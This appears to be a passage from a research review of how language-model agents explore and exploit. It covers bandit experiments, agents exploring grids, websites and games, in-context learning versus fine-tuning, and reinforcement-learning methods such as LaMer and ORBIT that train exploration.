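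### Testing the two halves separately

A player can score low on a bandit problem because it gathered too little information or because it misread what it had, and the score alone doesn't show which. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested gathering and interpreting information separately, and a revised version added OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

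To test exploitation, researchers gave each model a complete history from a five-armed bandit and asked which arm had the highest average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the history was long or the top two arms were close. GPT-5-mini answered every question correctly. Part of the failure in 2024 therefore came from mistakes in tallying past rewards, which newer models no longer make, at least on problems of this size.

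The newer models still struggled in *contextual* bandits, where the best action depends on a situation that changes each round. In one test, the situation was an item in a room, such as an animal, and the actions included eating the food and leaving. Linear regression picked the best action 70% of the time, even though it assumes a straight-line formula and the rewards did not follow one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse than that in every setup, including those that condensed the history for them. GPT-4o did worst of all when it could run Python code.

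For exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked models to suggest a few promising options from a very large set. The UCB rule then chose among those options for 1,000 rounds. One task was to recommend films to each of 943 people from a list of 1,682. With ten suggestions from Mistral-7B, a small open model, UCB scored 735, compared with 570 with ten films drawn at random. In another task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and suggested five titles, which earned more reward the closer they were in meaning to the real one. Across six fields, the average reward was 0.68 to 0.83, compared with 0.39 to 0.52 for a method that picked titles of other papers by their similarity to the abstract. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so GPT-4o could not have remembered the titles.

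This does not contradict the 2024 result, because "explore" refers to a different skill in each paper. Harris and Slivkins tested whether a model can think of good things to try. Their models never had to decide when to retry an option after one poor result, which GPT-4 did badly.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested evidence gathering on its own in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. One of four buttons turns red 90% of the time, and the other three turn red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the 90% button. Only this answer is scored. The 46 people who completed the study played 100 games each, and every model played at least 1,400 in each condition.

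A perfect player is right 67.8% of the time. The people averaged about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. The researchers divided each player's shortfall into two parts. *Sampling loss* is the shortfall a perfect reasoner would have with the same evidence the player gathered, and *inference loss* is the further shortfall from drawing the wrong conclusion from that evidence. In the eight models tested with both low and high reasoning effort, high effort cut inference loss by 10.9 percentage points but sampling loss by only 3.0. With high effort, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people. Every model gathered evidence less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one setup.

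Thinking longer about which button to press did not solve this problem. With high reasoning effort, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for its sampling choices and 2,000 to 5,000 for its final answers, but its sampling improved less than its answers did.

The best policy in this game is to keep pressing the button that seems most likely to be the odd one. The odd button shows green with probability 0.1 and the others with probability 0.5, so each green result divides the odds that a button is the odd one by 5, and each red result multiplies them by 1.8. GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost without regard to the results. A model could do badly in this game by spreading its presses too evenly, a fault GPT-4 also showed when it gave probabilities, so the models' trouble isn't simply that they stick with a favourite.

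### Counting wasted moves

Exploration is easy to score in bandit problems because the agent always chooses from the same short list of options. In most tasks, though, an agent's earlier actions determine what it can do next. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measures exploration in such tasks by calculating how much reward a perfect player could earn using only what the agent has discovered. It attributes any reward that this player would still miss to the agent's poor exploration, and any further reward that the agent itself missed to poor exploitation.

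In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead judge each move using only the agent's actions. Their agent walks around a grid and finds out what is on a square only by stepping on it. Some squares hold subtasks with meaningless labels such as `ZLXP`. The agent can complete a subtask only after completing the ones it depends on, which may be elsewhere on the grid, so it often has to remember a subtask it couldn't do earlier and walk back to it.

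Before each move, the software lists the destinations that could be useful:

- If no known subtask is ready, only unvisited squares are useful, and a wasted move is an exploration error.
- If the final goal is ready, only its square is useful, and a wasted move is an exploitation error. The same applies to other ready subtasks once no unvisited squares remain.
- If some subtask is ready but the goal isn't, the agent may explore or go back, and a wasted move counts as both kinds of error.

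A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. This test alone would miss an agent that paces between two equally distant targets, since every step takes it nearer to one of them. The software therefore also counts an error when the agent loops or keeps returning to the same squares and paths without making progress. The method doesn't require a single best route, so agents with different strategies can all score well.

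Across the 13 models the researchers tested, success rates closely tracked exploration errors, with an R² of 0.947 (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit, here using the logarithm of the error rate). For exploitation errors, the R² was 0.006. The strong link with exploration errors is partly to be expected, because an agent can't finish a map if it never finds the subtasks. But the figures show that when models failed, it was mostly because they explored too little, and seldom because they ignored what they had found.

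Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in early 2026, solved every map. Weaker models did much better with small changes to their instructions or harness. Telling GPT-4.1 in one sentence to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while a sentence favouring exploitation lowered it to 50%. When the harness kept a structured record of the map and the subtasks, GPT-4.1 reached 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. A good record kept outside the model had also made up for much of the weakness in the 2024 bandit test.

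### Whether the failure persists

Models in 2026 still often settle on an option too early. In *Failing to Explore* (January 2026), simple strategies that explore first and exploit later beat language models on every task and with every budget of actions. When the task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, often found a minor peak early and made most of its remaining attempts near it.

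*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026) found almost the same pattern as in 2024. In each of 50 rounds, an agent handed work to one of two other agents, one better than the other. UCB chose the better one most of the time and occasionally tried the other. The language models typically settled on one agent within the first few rounds, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one.

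In the newest study, from October 2026, Karim and Keon (2026, *Explore or Confirm?*) gave five models a fixed number of noisy laboratory measurements to use on either testing new candidates or retesting promising ones. The models had no tools and no memory beyond the history in each prompt. Some of the data came from real proteins and was scrambled so that no model could recall the answers. Three models used most of their measurements on retests. On artificial data, another model trusted single readings too much, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy.

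Karim and Keon found that those models retested too much because they were short of ideas for what else to test. When the prompt listed untried candidates, the models retested less, and two of them chose much better on real protein data. This is consistent with the result for Gemma 2, which nearly matched UCB once the harness had made it try every arm.

The 2024 failure has become narrower but hasn't disappeared. GPT-5-mini can read a bandit history without mistakes, and the best models of early 2026 explored Park and colleagues' maps well enough to solve them all. In several experiments, models are still weak at deciding what to test next, and Guiomar and colleagues' results suggest that longer reasoning helps least with this. None of these experiments repeats the five-button test on the strongest models of late 2026 with their full reasoning, so those models might pass it.

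### When the options have meaning

A bandit is a fair test because a model can't know from its training which button is best, but this also makes it unlike most work. If a button is equally likely to have a 60% or a 40% chance of giving a reward, one press yields only about 0.03 bits of information about which it is. In the booking tool example, a single reply of "3 April" could settle the choice among 16 rules. Bandits mainly test patience with noisy evidence, and an agent that gives up on a button too soon may still do well with error messages, which are usually the same every time. GPT-4's good results on the easier bandit are consistent with this.

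Success on a bandit problem is weak evidence that an agent can explore an unfamiliar task. The arms are all listed in advance and stay available whatever the player does. An agent looking for a fault in a large program has to think of the possible causes itself. There may be thousands, too many to try in turn, so it has to use the names of files and functions to decide which to check. The film and title experiments are better evidence about this skill, and the models did well in them.

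Meaningful labels don't always help, however. Park and colleagues replaced the coded labels in some of their tasks with the steps of cooking pasta. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, and it made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%, as it got better at returning to ingredients it had found but worse at searching for the rest.

*Semantic Bandits* (August 2026) tested models on arms whose names pointed either to the best option or away from it. In a three-armed version about clothing, the open model OLMo-3.1-32B tried only one arm in nine turns, whichever names it saw. Its regret, adjusted to a common scale, was 0.00 with helpful names and 1.00 with misleading ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all the arms in both cases, which gave it slightly more regret than OLMo with helpful names (0.15) and much less with misleading ones (0.22).

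## Knowledge found in context compared with knowledge from training, 2025–2026

An agent in an unfamiliar environment depends heavily on facts that recently entered its context. These could be easier or harder for a model to use than facts stored in its weights. Measuring the agent's uncertainty in bits doesn't capture any such difference, because a bit from a tool call counts the same as a bit from training.

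### The same facts by two routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They took Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and either put new facts in its context or *fine-tuned* it on the same facts, which means continuing its training so that its weights change. They then asked the fine-tuned model the questions without the facts in its context.

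The facts had to be new to the model, so the researchers invented them. One set contained a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different opening words. The model was tested on the reverse, whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Another set contained 69 syllogisms. In one, given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model had to pick "all troff are yomp" from six possible statements. For a larger set, the researchers took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and spread the result over 2,200 short articles.

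The gap was widest on a set of fictional celebrities from earlier research. The model learned, for example, that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and then had to choose the director's name from four options. It was right nearly every time when all the facts were in context, but almost never after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had followed a description in training, because it had learned which names tend to end such sentences.

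Training a model on "Daphne Barrington is the director" makes the description more likely after the name, but doesn't make the name more likely after the description. When the sentence is in the context instead, the model can use it in either direction.

In the other tests, the context had a smaller advantage. Fine-tuning did better than chance on the syllogisms, though much worse than the context, and it got some reversals right in the larger set, where other facts pointed to the same answer. Neither method worked well when the model knew only which group a category belonged to and had to infer everything else. Nonsense words may also have lowered accuracy in context, since accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names. With a smaller version of the model, fine-tuning did better than the context on some tests, including the syllogisms.

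The proposed fix uses in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a model reads the facts in context and writes out what follows from them. For example, from "trillips are taller than zax" it writes that zax are shorter than trillips. It also reads each document alongside all the others and draws conclusions that connect them. Fine-tuning on the original facts plus these inferences worked far better than fine-tuning on the facts alone, and often better than having the facts in context. The inferences add no new information, but generating them takes extra compute, and someone has to decide in advance which kinds will be useful.

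An agent rarely knows in advance which facts it will need later. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to an old experiment in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered through a maze and ignored the food and water. When the rats were later hungry, they ran straight to the food, so they had learned where it was before they had any use for it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that models mostly fail to store such incidental facts in their weights in a form they can use for a different task. They propose keeping the original experience and putting it back into the context when a new task requires it. This improved performance on many of their tests, but they used an oracle that always retrieved the right experience, which a real agent would have to find for itself.

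### When someone supplies the knowledge

An agent that has found a rule still has to apply it. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from Tencent and Fudan University, isolates this step by giving the model all the information it needs. (Continual Learning Bench is a different test, about learning over a series of tasks.) Experts wrote 500 contexts containing fictional legal systems, new programming languages, altered historical events, obscure manuals and experimental data. The contexts come with 1,899 tasks in total, and preparing each context and its tasks took about 20 hours.

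Ten models from 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. When one model was tested without the context, it solved less than 1%, so nearly all of the success came from knowledge the models had just read.

The models probably understood far more of the material than these scores suggest, because a task has 16.6 requirements on average and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about 25% of tasks of that length. But someone following a procedure often needs every step, and then the strict score is the relevant one.

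One task shows how a model can understand a document and still fail. The model was given the manual for a drone delivery system, and the user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to call the function, but it met two of the four requirements. The alternative it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, which was in the manual, and never filled in the drone's number or the destination.

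GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its failures and misapplied something in 62%, with some failures involving both. More reasoning raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. All the models did worse with longer inputs. They also did worse when they had to work out a rule from data, as an agent that explores usually must. Their average on tasks built around experiments, observations and simulations was about 12%, roughly 6 points below their average on tasks that stated the rules.

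Later work largely rules out the possibility that the missing requirements were unfair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements to the task or its context and found only 0.4% that a reader could not derive. Twelve methods for helping a model use its context gave limited gains over showing it the whole text.

### When there are only examples

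Tools often have no documentation, but an agent can see how others have used them. In *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025) replaced the documentation for three sets of office and customer-service tools with demonstrations. (An API is the set of functions that a program offers to other programs.) Each demonstration consisted of a user's request, the calls already made and the next call, and was taken from a successful run by an agent that had the real documentation.

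GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the retail tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service test, when given five demonstrations of each function, and 86.3% when given the official documentation. It solved 27.7% when given only documentation that a model had generated from the same demonstrations. Adding the example calls back to the generated documentation raised this to 58.2%. Converting the demonstrations into documentation evidently made them about half as useful, mostly because the generated documents described the inputs badly.

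Much of this is due to the "#" that must begin every order number in τ-Bench. Half of the benchmark's functions need an order number, and an agent that leaves out the "#" gets the error "Order not found", as if the order didn't exist. The successful demonstrations must have contained the "#", but none of the generated documents mentioned the requirement.

Patel and colleagues then let the agent practise on training tasks while a second model criticised every call and wrote guidelines. In two runs, the guidelines included an instruction to remove the "#". The agent, now running on o3-mini, solved 10% of the tasks with this method. When the researchers inserted a sentence stating that the "#" was mandatory, the agent solved 49%.

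The booking agent could learn from its errors because the messages named the missing field. "Order not found" gives much less information about the real problem, and the reviewing model explained it incorrectly. Practice did help when error messages were more informative. On WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, the agent learned from the guidelines to look up a customer's ID before deleting the customer, and success rose from 30% with generated documentation to as much as 42.5%. Adding the raw practice record to the demonstrations barely improved results on either test.

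On WorkBench, GPT-4o-mini scored 50.7% with demonstrations and 17.2% with the official documentation. The higher score may not reflect a better understanding of the tools. The test tasks often had the same form as the demonstrated ones, as the researchers point out, so the agent could copy a call and change the details.

### When the agent must explore first

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents*, sent agents to explore websites before giving them any task. The agent has no examples and does not know what users will ask for. The procedure runs as follows:

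1. A model reads a description of the site and invents ten characters with something to try, such as a first-time user who searches for a flight without choosing a date.
2. An agent plays each character for up to 30 actions. After every action, a model compares the page before and after and writes down a rule, such as "clicking Go opens a calendar". The rules so far go back into the agent's context to steer it towards actions it hasn't tried.
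3. A reasoning model deletes rules that are repeated or obvious.
4. The harness adds the remaining rules to the context for every later task on that site.

The researchers tested this on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of common types of website. The table gives the success rates of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Site | Tasks | Without exploration | With exploration |
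|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (code hosting) | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Reddit (forum) | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2% | 23% |

GPT-4.1's rise from 2% to 23%, the paper's main result, amounts to about ten more tasks out of 48. The weaker GPT-4o-mini solved 12% of the same tasks without any exploration, which suggests that GPT-4.1's 2% was an unusually low starting point. Chen and colleagues report an overall rise from 30% to 35%, but the rise is only from 33.8% to 34.6% if each row of the table is weighted by its number of tasks.

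The results for GPT-4o-mini are the better evidence. Exploration by GPT-4.1 raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 12% to 18%, with gains on each individual site but no change on tasks that spanned several sites. When GPT-4o-mini did its own exploring, it scored 19%, so the gain did not come just from a stronger model's knowledge.

How much exploration adds depends on what training has left out. Chen and colleagues suggest that the drops on three sites occurred because a shop's search box works as anyone would expect, so the rules gave the model little new information and made its context longer.

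Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Manuals and Tasks*, explored game worlds more systematically with a program called AutoContext. It fills in a document with fixed headings for places, objects and the requirements of each action, and marks anything not yet seen as "Unknown". For example, the entry for a corridor in a house may list an exit to the east that leads to "Unknown".

A planner model looks for these gaps and proposes a sequence of actions to fill one, such as going from the kitchen to the corridor and then east. The harness carries out the sequence, replaying earlier moves to get back to the starting point. Another model proposes changes to the document, checks each one against what happened and applies those that match. The program also keeps a branching record of every path it has tried, including failures, so that the planner doesn't repeat them. The program stops when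 no gaps remain or its budget runs out. Other agents then receive the finished document in their prompts.

The main test was a cooking game in which the agent has to find a recipe, ingredients and tools in up to 12 rooms, then prepare and eat the meal. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, succeeded in 37% of attempts with the ReAct harness alone and 95% when it also had the document. Extra steps do not explain the difference, because ReAct alone reached 37% within 400 steps and did no better with 1,600. Success also depended on how the program explored, falling to 40% when random actions replaced the planner and to 51% without the record of past paths.

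GPT-4.1, the stronger model, needed the document less. With unlimited steps, it succeeded 93% of the time without the document and 100% with it. With only 50 steps, the document raised its success rate from 33% to 83%. Having the results in advance saves time for a model that explores well and gives a model that explores badly information it may never find on its own.

Cai and colleagues also tested parts of the document separately, after removing instructions on how to use the actions. In the cooking game, facts about places and objects raised success from 22.7% to 82.7%, while rules about actions raised it only to 25.3%. In Crafter, a survival game in which players make tools from raw materials, the rules mattered more, raising the score from 15.6 to 22.2, compared with 18.0 for facts about places and objects. Most of the gain in the cooking game therefore came from knowing the layout and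 contents of one house, which doesn't help in another. Learning the Crafter rules is closer to learning how an environment works, but the model may have known some of them from training because Crafter is a published game.

### Cost, examples, durability and capacity

AutoContext took an average of 418 steps to document a cooking game. A successful ReAct run took 60.7 steps without the document and 42.7 with it. At that rate, it takes about 23 successful runs in the same house to save as many steps as the exploration used. Exploring first is therefore not worthwhile for a single meal, unless the agent would otherwise fail. Chen and colleagues put the one-time exploration of a website at about 7 million tokens. The model also has to process the resulting notes on every later task, which isn't necessary for knowledge in its weights.

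Training requires more work up front. Chen and colleagues compared their method with one that synthesises 870 practice tasks and trains a separate 8-billion-weight model to predict what each click will do. The training-based method raised GPT-4o-mini's score on WebArena from 12% to 13.5%, compared with 18% using written rules. Its predictions took about 140 seconds per step.

Models also need fewer examples to learn from context than from fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues invented a mathematical procedure, a bit like taking a derivative but with different rules, and varied the number of worked examples. With only a few, models generally did better when the examples were in the context than when they were fine-tuned on them. With more examples, results from context stayed about the same while results from fine-tuning kept improving. A company with three examples of how its tool works should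 therefore put them in the prompt, but one with thousands may do better to train on them.

Knowledge in a model's weights lasts through every later session, but a developer can remove or correct it only by more training, which may damage other things the model has learned. An agent's notes last only if a harness saves them, but anyone can correct a single line, and another model can read them. For Crafter, Cai and colleagues had one DeepSeek model write the notes and a cheaper one use them.

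The greatest weakness of context is its limited capacity. Patel and colleagues found that 15 demonstrations per function were too many for GPT-4o's context on τ-Bench, and its score fell from 54.6% to 0. Even text that fits can reduce performance, as CL-bench shows with scores that decline as length increases. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their document could not hold a large shop's catalogue, and suggest using it to record how the shop works and looking up products when needed.

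### What training still has to supply

All of these agents brought knowledge or abilities from training. Dou and colleagues describe their test as one where the knowledge is new but the model brings the ability to reason about it. Exploring also depends on training. Searching for a flight without a date is a good experiment because many forms require a date, which a model knows from training. Taking the eastern exit marked "Unknown" makes sense only to a model that already knows what exits are.

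In one of the practice runs by Patel and colleagues, an agent had to reply to an email. It made up an ID, 12345678, and the tool returned "Email not found". The agent then searched for the email, read the real ID in the result and replied correctly. The error message contained no instruction to search. The agent already had the general knowledge that looking up a record usually reveals its ID, and needed only the number from this mailbox.

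Models learn during training how to use information in their context. In *Latent learning*, the model could make good use of retrieved experiences only if its training examples had also rewarded it for using information from earlier in the same example. Similarly, the network that Wang and colleagues trained in 2016 had learned from many earlier problems that the last arm was worth pulling. Developers can also directly train language models to explore, which shapes habits like these.

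Knowledge from training adds to what the agent finds, and it also affects which experiments the agent tries and how much it learns from each result. Two agents can get different amounts of usable evidence from the same error message, so the total information available to them doesn't measure how much they can use. In AutoContext, the researchers supplied some of this guidance by designing the document's headings, which showed the planner what was worth finding out.

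### Whether a fixed model can learn

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper by Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), argues against calling exploration by a fixed model curiosity, because the results change only the model's input, not the function it computes. The paper calls this *interaction-level exploration* and contrasts it with *model-level adaptation*, in which the part of a system that predicts the environment improves.

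Under one proposed definition, a curious agent meets four conditions. It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions, its predictions improve because of what it observes during the episode, and it chooses actions partly to learn from the results. The fourth condition is that the improvement outlasts the context in which it arose. An agent without a given goal must also choose its own questions.

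In-context learning is a borderline case on this account. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model's predictions can improve as results accumulate in its context, which may satisfy the first two conditions. But nothing makes the agent choose informative actions, and the improvement is lost when the context is gone. They do not require the weights to change, and one system they count as meeting all four conditions writes its hypotheses about the environment in ordinary sentences and revises them.

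But success at a task may not depend on whether the agent's weights or its context changed, because its next action depends on both, and a change in either can turn a wrong action into a right one. DeepSeek-V3 had the same weights when it cooked 37% of the meals as when it cooked 95%. In the experiments with fictional celebrities, changing the context allowed inferences that changing the weights did not.

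This reply answers the complaint about a fixed function well, but the other two conditions less well. If the agent keeps no notes, the wholesaler pays for the same trial calls again tomorrow. Choosing actions for what they reveal mattered in the cooking game, where replacing the planner with random actions removed nearly all of the benefit. AutoContext meets much of the standard, since it looks for gaps and keeps what it finds. But Amayuelas and colleagues also require an agent to predict the result of an action and check the prediction, which AutoContext doesn't do.

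Some proposed tests would make the dispute less about words. An evaluator asks the agent to predict the results of actions it has not tried, lets it make some observations, and asks again. Its predictions should improve more than those of a second agent that did not see the observations. The evaluator then clears the context but leaves the agent its notes. If the predictions stay accurate, and deleting the notes too makes them worse, the agent learned something from the environment and stored it in the notes.

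## Training language models to explore, 2025–2026

Cai and colleagues made a fixed model explore well by building a planner around it. Developers can also try to train a model to explore, as Duan and colleagues did with RL² and small networks in 2016. From 2025, several groups tried this with language models. One obstacle was that the reinforcement learning developers already used to turn these models into agents can make them explore less.

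### Why rewarding success can discourage exploration

In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, each time from a fresh start. Each attempt earns a reward *R*, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, which the training software converts into an *advantage*:

A = (R − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

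Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the actions in the others less likely.

Suppose the booking agent makes eight attempts and three succeed. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure gets −0.77. In one failed attempt, the agent tested the tool and worked out that day 1 is 1 February, but ran out of calls before it could book. In another, it sent 62 over and over. Both attempts get −0.77, so training discourages the testing as much as the repetition. The next attempt starts with an empty context, so the discovery can't lead to a reward later either.

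Training still rewards exploration that leads to success before the attempt ends. But the model may gradually memorize facts about the training environments in its weights, and exploring them then wastes steps.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly agents explore an environment. For each environment, they listed checkpoints that a competent explorer should be able to find, such as a reachable room, an important object or a condition that an action requires. *Exploration checkpoint coverage* is the share of these that the agent reaches, sees or otherwise verifies. The agents had up to 100 steps and no task, only an instruction to explore and gather useful information. The environments were ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory called ScienceWorld, and TextCraft, a crafting game with hidden recipes.

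The researchers also tested whether the exploration was useful, using a procedure called *explore-then-act*. An agent first explores without a task and then summarises what it found, including layouts, conditions for actions and failed attempts. The harness puts this summary into the prompt of an agent that attempts the actual task. To compare explorers fairly, the researchers used the same small model, Qwen3-4B, to carry out the tasks every time. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points each explorer's summary added to Qwen3-4B's success rate.

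| Explorer | Average coverage | Effect of its notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task-only training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task-only training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on task success alone lowered coverage in both models. Qwen2.5-7B covered less mostly because it stopped sooner, after 7 steps in ScienceWorld instead of 63. Qwen3-4B explored ALFWorld for longer after training, 35.5 steps instead of 19.2, but found slightly less. The notes from every small model did more harm than good, so a poor explorer may be better off starting the task without exploring first.

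Ye and colleagues then rewarded exploration separately. For every five attempts at a task, the model made one attempt with no task and was rewarded for the coverage it achieved. After this mixed training, Qwen3-4B succeeded at 77.2% of tasks when it started them directly, compared with 73.9% after task-only training. Exploring first raised its success rate to 79.5% but slightly lowered the task-only model's. The 2.3-point gain is modest for an additional phase of exploration.

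Mixed training changed the model's behaviour more than its scores. In failed attempts, the task-only model repeated an earlier action 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. After mixed training, the model repeated an earlier action 24.9% of the time and recovered from errors 20.1% of the time. Its performance also fell the least when the researchers moved ALFWorld's objects and changed the conditions for using them.

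This reward requires someone to list in advance what is worth finding in each training environment. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) instead adds a curiosity term to the task reward. The term is designed to make the agent visit a wider range of states within an episode.

### LaMer and credit across attempts

Training can also reward exploration that leads to success in a later attempt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, a method that applies meta-reinforcement learning to language models. As in Reflexion, the model writes a reflection after each failure and tries again from the same starting state, but LaMer also keeps the failed attempt in the model's context. The model gets up to three attempts and stops when it succeeds. Unlike Reflexion, LaMer trains the model on these sequences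 of attempts, crediting each action with rewards from its own attempt and discounted rewards from later ones.

For an action in the first attempt, the credit is

G = g + γg′ + γ²g″

where *g* is the reward from that action to the end of its own attempt, and *g′* and *g″* are the rewards of the second and third attempts. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues normally used 0.6. They trained the reflections too, using the reward from the next attempt.

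Suppose the booking agent has two attempts, each too short to both test the tool and make a booking. If it guesses a numbering rule, it succeeds 30% of the time, and if that fails, a second guess also succeeds 30% of the time. If it spends the first attempt testing the tool, that attempt always fails, but the second succeeds 90% of the time. A success is worth 1.

| First move | Ordinary training | Two attempts, γ = 0.6 |
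|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.70 × 0.30 ≈ 0.43 |
| Test the tool | 0 | 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 |

With these numbers, ordinary training favours guessing first, but LaMer's credit favours testing first once γ exceeds about 0.43. A higher γ wasn't always better in the experiments, where 0.9 worked best for MineSweeper and 0.6 for the other two games.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on MineSweeper, Sokoban (a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets) and Webshop (a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description). They compared LaMer with the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, giving both the same number of attempts in each training update. The figures are success rates in percent.

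| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | Ordinary with notes, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer beat ordinary training by 11.8 percentage points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) But the ordinary model started every attempt without any record of the earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues also ran a fairer test of what the training added, giving the ordinary model the same record and reflections that LaMer had. LaMer's lead was still large, at 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points.

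LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt at MineSweeper and Webshop, as one would expect if it had learned to give up some immediate success for information. Restarting MineSweeper from the same state should leave the mines where they were, so an agent that hits one can avoid it on the next attempt. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible from the start and there is nothing hidden to explore, so LaMer's gain there probably comes from better planning after a failure.

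LaMer's written reflections helped it more than the record of its past attempts. With reflections alone, it scored 56.4% on Sokoban, 80.5% on MineSweeper and 92.8% on Webshop, higher than with both reflections and the record. With the record alone, it scored 34.8% on Sokoban. The reflections aren't always sound, however. In one MineSweeper example, the model recommends cells "not adjacent to any already revealed cells" and then justifies them by the numbers on revealed cells right beside them.

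LaMer still did better than ordinary training on harder versions of the games. It led by 10 points in Sokoban with the most boxes and by 5 in MineSweeper with the most mines. Models also trained on four kinds of ALFWorld chore and were tested on two others. LaMer succeeded at 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and at 50.2% of those that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because each attempt can start only after the previous one ends.

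*MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against other players. Its agents carry histories and reflections across episodes in the same way, and they also did well against opponents they had not faced in training.

### PAPRIKA and ORBIT

A model could learn to explore the games it practised without getting better at exploring others. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar et al., 2025) aimed for the broader skill with a method called PAPRIKA. A language model generates its own attempts at a varied set of tasks that require gathering information, and is then trained to prefer the more successful ones. Tajwar and colleagues report that the learned behaviour carries over to entirely unseen tasks without further training. Jiang and colleagues object that learning from stored attempts limits a model to imitation, since it can't try something new during training and see whether it works.

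In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that PAPRIKA had a success rate of only 2% on the code-breaking game Mastermind. Their own method, ORBIT, trains a model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tests it on Mastermind and maze navigation. The model plays three episodes of each task with the full transcript in its context. Its reward is the number of episodes it wins, so sacrificing the first episode can increase the reward if it helps the model win the next two. Unlike LaMer, ORBIT has no discount and no separate reflection step.

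The main comparison used Qwen3-8B and 256 versions of each test game. Training for the ordinary model used the same five games but rewarded each episode separately. The table shows the success rate in the third episode.

| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The ORBIT model's success rate rose with each episode on both games, while the ordinary model's soon levelled off or fell. After failing twice in one maze, the ORBIT model wrote a short summary of the routes it had tried and chose a different one, although it had not been told to reflect.

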